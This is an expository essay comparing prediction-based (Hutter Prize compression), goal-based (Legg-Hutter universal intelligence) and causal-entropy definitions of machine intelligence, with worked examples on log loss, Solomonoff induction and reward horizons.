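# Prediction, goal achievement and causal entropy as measures of intelligence: Hutter, Legg and Hutter, Wissner-Gross and Freer

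## The three proposals and the terms they share

Artificial intelligence research has no agreed definition of intelligence. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) regards this as the key problem of the field because, without a definition, researchers repeat the same arguments and cannot rigorously compare approaches or judge overall progress.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) accept that IQ tests measure something stable in people that predicts, among other things, how well a child will do at school. These tests are hard to apply to machines. An IQ score places a person within a population whose average the test designers set at 100. Machines have no such stable population, since some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps shifting the average. The test items do not carry over either, because any computer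 can easily do the memory tasks and sums once considered hallmarks of human intelligence. Survival and number of offspring are also poor measures. Legg and Hutter remark that if either were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

A definition that covers machines with unfamiliar senses, bodies and speeds must therefore rest on something more basic than items from human tests. Three mathematical proposals attempt this. One starts from prediction, one from achieving goals, and one from the range of futures a system keeps open.

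### The proposals, 1964 to 2013

The mathematics behind the prediction proposal is much older than the proposal. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi dates the crucial results of Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, to 1960 and the years after. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff argued that almost every problem of induction amounts to extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. One of the methods in that paper gives each sequence a prior probability that depends on the length of the programs that print it on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, later drew on this work to argue that whoever compresses data better can predict it better, and that good prediction is the key to acting intelligently. In August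 2006, he announced a cash prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, as reported in KurzweilAI's *Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (2006).

By then Hutter had already published a second proposal, with Shane Legg of the Swiss research institute IDSIA. Legg and Hutter gave a two-page statement of it in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). They submitted the full journal article in September 2006, and it appeared online in November 2007. They began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what these had in common. Nearly all describe an individual who deals with some external situation. Most imply success, and so a goal. The stress on learning and adaptation implies that the individual does not know the situation fully in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features in the sentence for which the paper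 is known: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. It grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run.

The third proposal came from physics. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), published in *Physical Review Letters*, describes a force that pushes a physical system toward states that leave a greater diversity of future paths open. Wissner-Gross, a physicist, and Freer, a mathematician, drew on cosmology, the study of planetary development, and Go programs that choose moves by maximising the number of game states still accessible. In their simulations, the force swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it on a cart, and it produced behaviour resembling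 tool use and cooperation, although nobody had given the systems a goal.

### What the names refer to

Hutter's name is on two of the three proposals, and their labels are easy to confuse. "Universal intelligence", written Υ (upsilon), is the measure that Legg and Hutter published together. Bennett (2025) calls it "Legg-Hutter intelligence", and the University of Cambridge's notice for the seminar *Solomonoff Induction and a Definition of Intelligence* uses "Hutter-Legg Intelligence". "Universal Artificial Intelligence" is Hutter's name for his wider theory, which runs from induction through prediction and decision to action, and yields both AIXI and the measure.

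Υ measures reward, so an agent that predicts its observations very well but never acts on the predictions can score poorly. A poor predictor can also receive full reward. Legg and Hutter describe an environment so complex that an agent could hardly predict its next observation, but which gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing.

"Predictive ability" is therefore the wrong description of Υ, though it is a fair one of Hutter's compression thesis. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a critical essay on the contest, reads the thesis this way, treating the contest as a clean expression of the idea that prediction measures intelligence. "Predictive ability" also describes one component of Υ, the weights on the environments. These weights come from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and on average they reward an agent for betting on simple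 explanations of what it has seen so far.

Hutter's own wording has contributed to the confusion. In the FAQ on the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page, he writes that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures". A few answers later, he informally defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and names compression and utility maximisation as the two key concepts for a formal definition. The second passage states his view more carefully. Compression supplies a model of the world, and a separate decision theory turns the model into actions.

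The size of the claim made for causal entropic forces depends on the source. Wissner-Gross and Freer call their paper a "first step" toward a formal link between intelligence and entropy, and offer a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. They suggest that their work could lead to physical measures of how adaptive a system is, but they do not define an intelligence score. Wissner-Gross went further when he spoke to a reporter for Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), describing a "grand unified theory of intelligence". The work should be judged by the paper's more modest claim, because the paper contains the mathematics.

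### Agent, environment, policy, reward, horizon

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The record of these exchanges is the history. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from that history. If the rule involves chance, it gives a probability to each action. Legg and Hutter use one symbol, π, for both the agent and its policy because the policy is the only thing about the agent that affects its score. Two machines that work differently inside but have the same policy are equally intelligent by their measure.

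A *reward* is a number the environment sends the agent, indicating how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter arrived at the idea by thinking about animals. A tester cannot explain a task to a rat or assume that an arbitrary machine understands language, but can reward either one for the right behaviour. The agent always seeks more reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but the tester can change what the agent must do to earn that reward by changing the environment.

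Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses whether the toss will show zero, one or two heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of tosses and one head in 32%. Always guessing one then does badly, while a player who keeps count of past tosses will soon switch to guessing two.

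The *horizon* is how far into the future rewards or paths count, and changing it can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with a second agent that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has earned about 90 and the second 36. Their totals are equal at turn 640, and after that the second agent is ahead.

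A common remedy is to multiply each reward by a constant factor below 1 for every turn of delay. With a factor of 0.95, the agent looks about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this for a universal measure, arguing that some task will always need a longer view. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that the preference for early or late reward becomes part of each environment. Wissner-Gross and Freer keep an explicit time horizon, τ, which the user of the theory has to choose.

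### Entropy, log loss and Kolmogorov complexity

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is seldom a surprise. The number of heads in the fair two-coin game has 1.5 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of written English at about 1 bit per character, which Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, cites as the limit on compressing it. Wissner-Gross and Freer use physicists' units, defining entropy with the natural logarithm and Boltzmann's constant, but this doesn't change which of two states has more entropy.

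*Log loss* scores a forecast, in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half and 2 bits if it was a quarter. A 90% forecast has a loss of only 0.15 bits if the event occurs but 3.3 bits if it does not. In the long run, no forecaster's average loss can be lower than the entropy of the source, and only a forecaster who states the true probabilities matches it. In the two-coin game, giving each of the three results a probability of one third leads to an average loss of 1.58 bits per toss, compared with an entropy of 1.5 bits.

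Log loss links prediction to compression. As the Hutter Prize page explains, arithmetic coding uses a probabilistic model of some data to compress it, and the compressed file's length is within one bit of the model's total log loss on the data. Decompressing the file also requires the model, so a fair comparison of file sizes has to include the model's length.

Entropy describes a distribution, whereas *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, describes a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object:

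$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$ and $U$ is the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea with a string of a trillion zeros. The string is enormous, but a very short program can loop a trillion times and print a zero each time, and the count itself takes only 40 bits to write. A random string of the same length has no such shortcut. There are simply too few short programs to go round: fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves. Looks can deceive, though. The first thousand digits of π pass for noise until somebody recognises them, and from then on a small program prints them all and predicts the next one.

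Kolmogorov complexity is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, but Gács and Vitányi (2011), in their obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, credit Solomonoff with inventing the field first. Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions independently in 1963 and 1964, and Solomonoff's work received little attention until Kolmogorov began citing it in 1968.

No program can compute K for every string, so in practice people can only approximate it. K also depends on $U$, the *reference machine*, which is the universal Turing machine on which program lengths are measured. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest program by at most the translator's length, whatever the string. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines, but their measure halves an environment's weight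 for each extra bit of complexity, so ten additional bits divide the weight by 1,024.

In Υ, K applies to the rule that governs an environment, not to the data the environment produces. The rule "toss a fair coin each turn" is short, so a coin-tossing environment counts as simple even though the resulting sequence of heads and tails almost surely cannot be compressed much.

### What each quantity scores

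Log loss, or the size of a compressed file, scores a forecaster on a body of data, and the forecaster cannot affect what comes next in that data. Υ scores an agent across every computable environment, and the agent's actions help determine its observations and rewards. Causal path entropy scores a state, such as a pole hanging down or standing upright, under given dynamics and up to a given horizon. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes it as a measure of the diversity of an agent's future options, but the formula includes neither a reward nor a forecast, and two controllers of very different skill receive the same score if they are in the same state under the same dynamics. A forecaster does well when it can encode the data in few bits, whereas a causal entropic force pushes a system toward the states whose futures would take a forecaster the most bits to encode. Comparing the three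 proposals on one case requires turning each into a policy, by adding a rule for choosing actions to the forecaster and by having a system move toward whichever reachable state has the highest path entropy.

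## Intelligence as prediction: Hutter's case for compression

Hutter writes that intelligent action depends on good decisions, which need predictions. Predictions usually come from a model of the environment, which the agent has to build from its past observations. Building this model is induction, and Hutter holds that compression measures how well a program does it. To shorten a file without loss, a program must find regularities in the data, and predicting what comes next relies on the same regularities. Compression is also practical to measure. "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers," Hutter writes on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page.

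Each compression method relies on a particular kind of regularity. In the podcast episode *The Hutter Prize*, Bell tried several methods on 100 MB of Wikipedia text. Run-length encoding replaces a row of identical characters with one character and a count. It shrinks a "No!" with 24 o's from 26 bytes to 6, but English rarely repeats a letter that often, so the Wikipedia file grew to 189 MB. Huffman coding, which gives common characters shorter codes, reduced the file to 64 MB. The standard program gzip, which also replaces repeated strings with pointers to their earlier occurrence, reduced it to about 36 MB. The last winner of Hutter's contest on this file, in 2017, compressed it to 15.3 MB.

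To get from 36 MB to 15 MB, a program must find subtler patterns than repeated strings. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter removes twelve words from a sentence in a Wikipedia article on markup languages and asks what a reader would need to know to restore them. A reader with no English could fill a few gaps by matching strings, since the words "HTML and XML" have already appeared once before "documents". Other gaps require grammar. To guess the missing word "two" in a phrase about the number of types of reference, the reader must count the types named later in the sentence. Only someone who knows markup languages is likely to guess "attribute" and "values". A compressor saves space on every word it can guess, so Hutter concludes that the best possible compression of an encyclopaedia requires understanding it.

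Mahoney, who helps Hutter run the contest, goes further and argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. He reasons that a program that could calculate the true probability of every possible continuation of a conversation could use those probabilities to reply as a person would.

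### From forecasts to file sizes

Mahoney's *Neural Network Compression FAQ* divides a predictive compressor into a predictor and an encoder. The predictor assigns a probability to each character that could come next. The encoder then gives the actual next character a short code if its assigned probability was high and a long one if it was low. Arithmetic coding encodes the whole message at once, which avoids rounding each character's code up to a whole number of bits.

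Suppose a coin has a three-quarters chance of landing heads, the forecaster uses that probability, and four tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. Before each toss, it divides the current interval in proportion to the forecast, giving the lower three quarters to heads and the upper quarter to tails. After the toss, it keeps the part that matches the result.

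| Toss | Probability the forecaster gave it | Log loss (bits) | Interval after the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.75 | 0.415 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Heads | 0.75 | 0.415 | 0 to 0.5625 |
| Tails | 0.25 | 2 | 0.4219 to 0.5625 |
| Heads | 0.75 | 0.415 | 0.4219 to 0.5273 |

The width of the last interval, 0.1055, is the product of the four probabilities, so its negative base-2 logarithm, 3.25 bits, is the forecaster's total log loss. The encoder then writes the shortest string of binary digits that begins a binary fraction inside the interval, whatever digits follow. That string is 0111, because no three-digit string works and every binary fraction that begins 0.0111 lies between 0.4375 and 0.5, inside the interval.

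To recover the tosses, the decompressor runs the same forecaster and divides the intervals the same way. The number 0.4375 falls in the parts for heads, heads, tails and heads, in that order.

A string of $k$ binary digits covers an interval of width $2^{-k}$, which has to fit inside the final interval, so the code can never be shorter than the log loss. It is always less than two bits longer, and an encoder that does not need to mark where the message ends can save one of those bits. With four tosses, rounding cancels the gain, since the code takes four bits and so does writing down the tosses. If the same four results come up again, the code for all eight is 0111100, which is seven bits long, compared with a log loss of 6.49.

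Over a thousand tosses, the rounding hardly matters. With 750 heads, the forecaster who knows the coin's bias has a log loss of 811 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for one who believes the coin is fair and 944 for one who believes it lands heads 90% of the time.

Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor. We add each possible next symbol to a separate copy of the history, compress the copies and compare their lengths. If the copy ending in heads compresses to one bit less than the copy ending in tails, the compressor implies that heads is twice as likely.

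These ideas predate Hutter's prize. Replying to Bowery's (2006) announcement of the prize on an online forum, Ted Dunning pointed out that a code built on estimated probabilities is shortest when the estimates equal the true ones, and compared this to results on maximum likelihood from the 1920s. In the slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) calls coding a solved problem because current encoders come extremely close to the theoretical limit. The difference between a good compressor and a very good one therefore lies almost entirely in the predictor. The mathematics is accepted, but the step from prediction to intelligence is disputed.

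### Choosing between patterns that fit

The forecaster in the coin example knew the true probabilities. Usually a forecaster has to infer them, and many explanations fit the same data. Legg and Hutter use a typical question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people say 10, because the $k$th number is $2k$. But the polynomial

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, and its fifth term is 58.

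The polynomial can be written as $2k + 2(k-1)(k-2)(k-3)(k-4)$, where the product is zero for the first four terms and 24 for the fifth. Changing the 2 in front of the product can make the fifth term any number, so the first four terms alone give no reason to prefer 10 to 58 or 11. People choose 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Legg and Hutter observe that the testers mark 10 as correct, and so treat the use of the razor as a sign of intelligence.

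Solomonoff gave the razor a numerical form. The *Solomonoff prior* gives each computable explanation $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff's predictor averages the forecasts of all these explanations, so that the probability of a sequence $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The method forecasts the next symbol by dividing the probability of the sequence with that symbol added by the probability of the sequence so far. Explanations that gave the observed data a low probability count for less in the average, but only those that ruled the data out drop out entirely. Hutter credits Epicurus with the principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham with the preference for short programs.

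For the number sequence, suppose the shortest program for the quartic is 20 bits longer than the one for $2k$. Its weight is then about a million times smaller. Both rules fit the first four numbers, so those numbers don't change the ratio, and the predictor strongly favours 10 as the fifth. If the fifth number is 58 instead, $2k$ is eliminated and the quartic remains possible.

The case for this method rests on a theorem. Suppose a computable distribution $\mu$, which the forecaster doesn't know, generates a sequence of zeros and ones. Because $\mu$ is one of the explanations in the average, $M(x)$ is never smaller than $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of a forecaster who knew $\mu$ from the start by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence is. In terms of files, not knowing $\mu$ lengthens the compressed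 file by at most the length of the shortest program that describes $\mu$.

A second inequality turns the extra bits into errors in the forecast probabilities. In the form that *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives, the expected squared errors, summed over all symbols and all steps, come to at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) times the expected extra log loss. With only two symbols, an error in the probability of a 1 comes with an equal and opposite error in the probability of a 0, so counting only one of them halves the total:

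$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the version for any set of symbols, which lacks the factor of one half and allows for a constant.

If the shortest description of the source is 100 bits long, the right-hand side is about 34.7, which limits the total squared error over an infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so on average the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 3,470 steps, and by 0.5 or more at no more than 139. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a related bound for deterministic sequences. If we subtract from 1 the probability that the predictor gave to the correct symbol at each step, the differences add up to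 at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or about 69 in this case.

According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first such bound 14 years after the prior itself. The bound covers every computable source without assuming that the data is stationary or that successive symbols are independent. However, the predictor cannot be implemented directly, because no computer can calculate $M$ exactly. The bound also does not specify when the errors will occur, so a predictor may do well for a million steps and then fail when a rule changes. And if a different reference machine adds 1,000 bits to the description of the source, the limit in the example rises from 35 to 381. Anyone applying the idea has to settle for programs that find some regularities in a reasonable time, and compare them on actual data.

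### A prize for compressing Wikipedia

Mahoney had already started such a comparison on 10 May 2006, three months before Hutter announced the prize (Mahoney, 2006, *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*). It ranks programs by how far they compress the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump from March 2006, counting the size of the decompressor. Mahoney sets no limit on time, memory or disk space and offers no prize money.

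In *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney explains the benchmark's purpose with an example from speech recognition. A good model of English should assign a far higher probability to "recognize speech" than to "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound alike. In his table of March 2026, gzip needs 322.6 MB for the file. The top-ranked program, nncp, needs 107,261,318 bytes and uses a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The runner-up, cmix, needs 108,244,767 bytes, and it takes 173 hours and about 31 GB of memory to compress the file.

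The Hutter Prize uses the same billion bytes, a file called enwik9, but restricts the computing power. Until 2020 it used the first 100 MB, the file in Bell's experiments. An entrant submits a compressor that produces a self-extracting archive, and the score is the combined size of the compressor and archive. Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no graphics processor. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and is about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' Intel test computer. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and the winner receives a share of €500,000 equal to the percentage improvement. The winner receives the money once the source code is public and the public has had at least 30 days to comment.

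The decompressor's size counts towards the score because an entrant could otherwise submit a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains enwik9 and prints it from an empty archive, for a score of zero. Counting it also introduces a trade-off familiar to anybody who fits models to data. A more detailed model predicts the data better, which leaves fewer errors to record, but takes more space to describe. The total is smallest for a model that captures the patterns that recur often enough to save more space than their description takes up. Hutter also counts the compressor's size, on the grounds that the compressor does the learning.

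| Date of entry | Entrants | Program | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 (baseline, no prize) | 116,673,681 | 0.933 |
| May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.923 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.913 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.901 |
| September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.886 |
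| June 2026 | Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 0.877 |
| July 2026 | David Freelan | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 0.868 |
| July 2026 | Vladimir Ivanov | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 0.803 |

Between July 2019 and September 2024, the record fell by 5%, or about 1% a year. Hutter expected it to fall no faster for the next 20 years or so, though he allowed that somebody might find a large improvement at any time. After almost two years without a new record, three came within a month in the summer of 2026. The last, by Ivanov, cut the total by 7.5% and earned €37,300. His program also beats everything in Mahoney's March 2026 table, where entrants can use unlimited time and memory and do not have to count the compressor.

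Shannon estimated from experiments with human readers that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Hutter takes the lower figure to mean that people might be able to compress enwik9 to 75 MB, and that a very intelligent machine should do better. The new record is 0.8 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range. The comparison with people is rough because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup, some of which is much more regular than prose.

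### What a smaller file is evidence of

Fraser doubts that the records track intelligence. In his view, winning programs often exploit the file's XML structure, its formatting and the conventions of English Wikipedia, and nobody knows how much of their success comes from grammar or meaning. He also argues that a model of deeper meaning, such as the structure of an argument, takes up more space than it saves.

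The entrants' descriptions give him some support. *fx2-cmix*, which won in September 2024, added some simple language processing, but it also changed the order in which the program compresses the articles. *cmix-obias*, one of the winners of July 2026, relied on 15 changes that made the program faster. Freelan used the time saved to run a 256-cell neural network that helps combine the forecasts. He also included a small pre-trained correction network with 23,002 bytes of weights.

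Hutter replies that tuning a program to enwik9 does little harm, because the file holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult. He argues that a program that predicts it better than people do would exceed human performance in human environments. He also expects the main progress to come from programs that learn rules from the text, since these will compress other texts well too. This is a reasonable answer for large improvements, but it is less convincing for an improvement of 1%, which an entrant can get by ordering the articles better, without adding any knowledge of the world to the program. One remedy is to test on more varied data. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* did so with a benchmark of sixteen heterogeneous parts, for general-purpose compressors only. Researchers have used language models to test the separate question of whether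 better text prediction goes with wider ability.

Another objection is that people remember the gist of a text and forget its exact words, whereas a contest entry must reproduce every byte, including the spelling mistakes. Hutter answers that enwik9 contains few errors and that every contestant has to encode the same ones. He adds that some errors carry information. Writers who use a German keyboard, for example, may swap y and z, and a program that linked these slips to an article's subject would have learned something about who writes on that subject.

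The essayist Gwern Branwen goes further, arguing in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* that counting model size toward the score has made the contest irrelevant to modern AI. By this measure, he writes, a model like GPT-5 comes out "stupider than a cat". Large language models predict text well because their developers train billions of parameters on enormous amounts of it. Branwen considers a model that is one terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits more on every byte of text. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model makes up for its extra size only after about 800 terabytes of text, which is 800,000 times the size of enwik9. On enwik9 itself, the same improvement saves 1.25 MB, so a model that needs more additional space than this to achieve it loses.

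Hutter answers part of this in his FAQ. An entrant does not have to include a network's trained weights, because the decompressor can recreate them. It starts with an untrained network, which a short program can describe. The network predicts the first piece of text, the decompressor decodes that piece, and the network trains on it before predicting the next. The compressor went through the same steps, so the two networks match at every point. The archive then contains only the corrections to the network's predictions, and the weights add nothing to the total, however many there are. Fabrice Bellard's nncp works this way. Its second version used a Transformer with 56 million parameters and beat cmix on enwik9 by more than 3% in January 2021, but it was too slow for the prize.

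Counting the program's size therefore excludes large pretrained models, but only the limits on time and hardware exclude large networks. Hutter defends these limits by arguing that the prize should reward ideas, and that a contest without limits would go to whoever could afford the most computing. He bans graphics processors because they favour algorithms that perform many identical operations at once. He also refuses to let entrants use a database of background knowledge without counting its size. He argues that Wikipedia should contain enough knowledge for a good program to extract its own, and that if it does not, the contest needs a larger file.

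This last argument does not refute Branwen's main point. Even with unlimited time, a network trained from scratch on one gigabyte of text will not learn what a language model learns from thousands of times as much. Branwen would stop counting a program's size in its score and prevent cheating by other means. Entrants would train on whatever they liked and submit a frozen system. The organisers would then run it within a fixed computing budget and score its predictions of changes to Wikipedia over the following month or year, which entrants could not have copied because the text did not exist when they submitted. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's forecasts, and the score would count only the additional bits an entrant saved, so copying the champion would gain nothing.

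Predicting future text avoids most of the problems that led Hutter to reject a separate test set. He worries that test material may overlap with the training data or leak to contestants, and that somebody could train a huge network on the whole internet, including the test set. None of this applies to edits that people have yet to make. But some years bring more surprising news than others, so scores from different years would be hard to compare under Branwen's scheme, whereas anybody can rerun a program from 2019 on enwik9 and get the same number of bytes.

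The two contests would also reward different abilities. Branwen's would favour a system that already knows a great deal, however much data and computing its training took. Hutter's favours a system that learns quickly from one gigabyte, because every poor forecast it makes while learning adds to the file. Hutter's contest therefore measures something closer to the quantity in Solomonoff's theorem, which limits the extra bits a predictor needs before it has worked out its source. A pretrained language model could easily win Branwen's contest and have no chance in Hutter's, although both measure prediction in bits.

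## Intelligence as achieving goals: the Legg-Hutter measure

A compressor works on data that it cannot influence. Criticising tests of this passive kind, Legg and Hutter remark: "Succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator!" Their own measure scores what an agent obtains by acting. It turns "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula:

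$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $E$ is the set of environments the measure includes, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$. The measure adds up the expected rewards over every environment in $E$, and each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for strings, but an environment is a rule, so Legg and Hutter list all the computable environments and use the complexity of an environment's number in the list.

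### From the definition to the formula

The formula has no separate symbol for the goals mentioned in the definition because each goal is part of the environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter have the environment send a reward between 0 and 1 in every cycle, and whoever specifies the environment decides what earns it. Chess with a reward for winning is therefore a different environment from chess with a reward for losing. A goal built into the agent would limit it to one task.

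Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply rewards is not quite realistic, because people do not receive rewards from the universe. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain is that person's own interpretation of what happened. A more accurate framework would put a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. For simplicity, they leave the goal system in the environment.

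Rewards that continue forever can add up to infinity, and then the totals of two agents cannot be compared. Discounting prevents this, but the usual kind requires choosing a horizon. Legg and Hutter also considered dividing the reward in cycle $i$ by $i^2$. An agent under this rule looks ahead in proportion to its age, much as people rarely plan for more years than they have lived. They settled on a simpler rule, which caps each environment's total reward at 1. This allows an environment to give its one unit of reward as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, or to give nothing for a million cycles and then everything at once, and a good agent has to cope with both.

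The set $E$ contains only computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. Most probability distributions have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction still allows chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss. Legg and Hutter argue that it also allows physics as we know it. Quantum and chaotic systems can be extremely hard to compute, but no established law makes them uncomputable. Even if somebody discovered an uncomputable process, computable environments would still approximate the world well in most situations.

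Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, because any positive weight added infinitely many times gives an infinite sum. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents for using Occam's razor, so they weight each environment $\mu$ by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, as in the Solomonoff prior.

Occam's razor does not have to succeed every time. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player receives the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player answers yes, but this time a yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew. The measure needs to reward such answers on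 average, which a sum over all environments can do.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. A complex environment can therefore be easy, as in their example of an intricate world that always gives the maximum reward. They weight by complexity because Occam's razor compares hypotheses about how an environment works, including the parts that have no bearing on the reward. The easy environment doesn't change the ranking of agents, since it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

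### From a random agent to one that plans

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents whose order seems obvious. An agent that picks its actions at random cannot exploit any regularity, so it comes last among agents that are not trying to fail. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well at chess and badly in almost every other environment. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Chess also has a small weight in the measure. If its rules take 500 bits more to describe than those of some trivial game, the trivial game counts about $10^{150}$ times as much.

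A simple learning agent beats both. It keeps a table of which rewards followed each action after each observation. In 90% of cycles, it takes the action with the highest estimated next reward, and in the rest, it acts at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that such a table can capture.

The table fails in a game where the agent can choose up or down and receives a reward only when its choice differs from its previous choice. The agent observes nothing else, so its table has one entry for up and one for down, and cannot record that up earns a reward only after down. An agent whose table covers the last two cycles can learn to alternate. It can also learn everything the simpler agent can, so it scores higher.

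More memory is no help with the playground slide. At the bottom of the slide, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing earns nothing. In the cycle after a climb, the agent slides down whatever it does, and earns $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is now the number of that later cycle. Counting cycles from 1, an agent that always rests receives

$$\frac{1}{32} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{128} + \dots = \frac{1}{16},$$

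while one that climbs in every odd cycle and slides in every even one receives

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots = \frac{1}{3}.$$

An agent that considers only the next reward rests, because resting earns $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing earns nothing immediately. Legg and Hutter's last simple agent adds up the next two rewards. Resting twice earns $2^{-k-4} + 2^{-k-5}$, but climbing and then sliding earns $2^{-k-1}$, which is more than five times as much, so it climbs. The same calculation gives the totals for some other policies.

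| Policy on the slide | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Always rest | 0.063 |
| Rest, but act at random in 10% of cycles | 0.082 |
| Act at random in every cycle | 0.225 |
| Climb in the first cycle, slide, then rest for ever | 0.266 |
| Alternate climbing and sliding | 0.333 |

The random agent earns almost three times as much here as a short-sighted learner that has settled on resting. This does not contradict the ranking, since Legg and Hutter claim only that the learner does better in almost all environments. But it shows that the order of the two agents depends on the whole sum, which nobody has calculated. Legg and Hutter argue for each step in the ranking by pointing out that the higher agent can use every regularity the lower one can, and some others. They say it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher.

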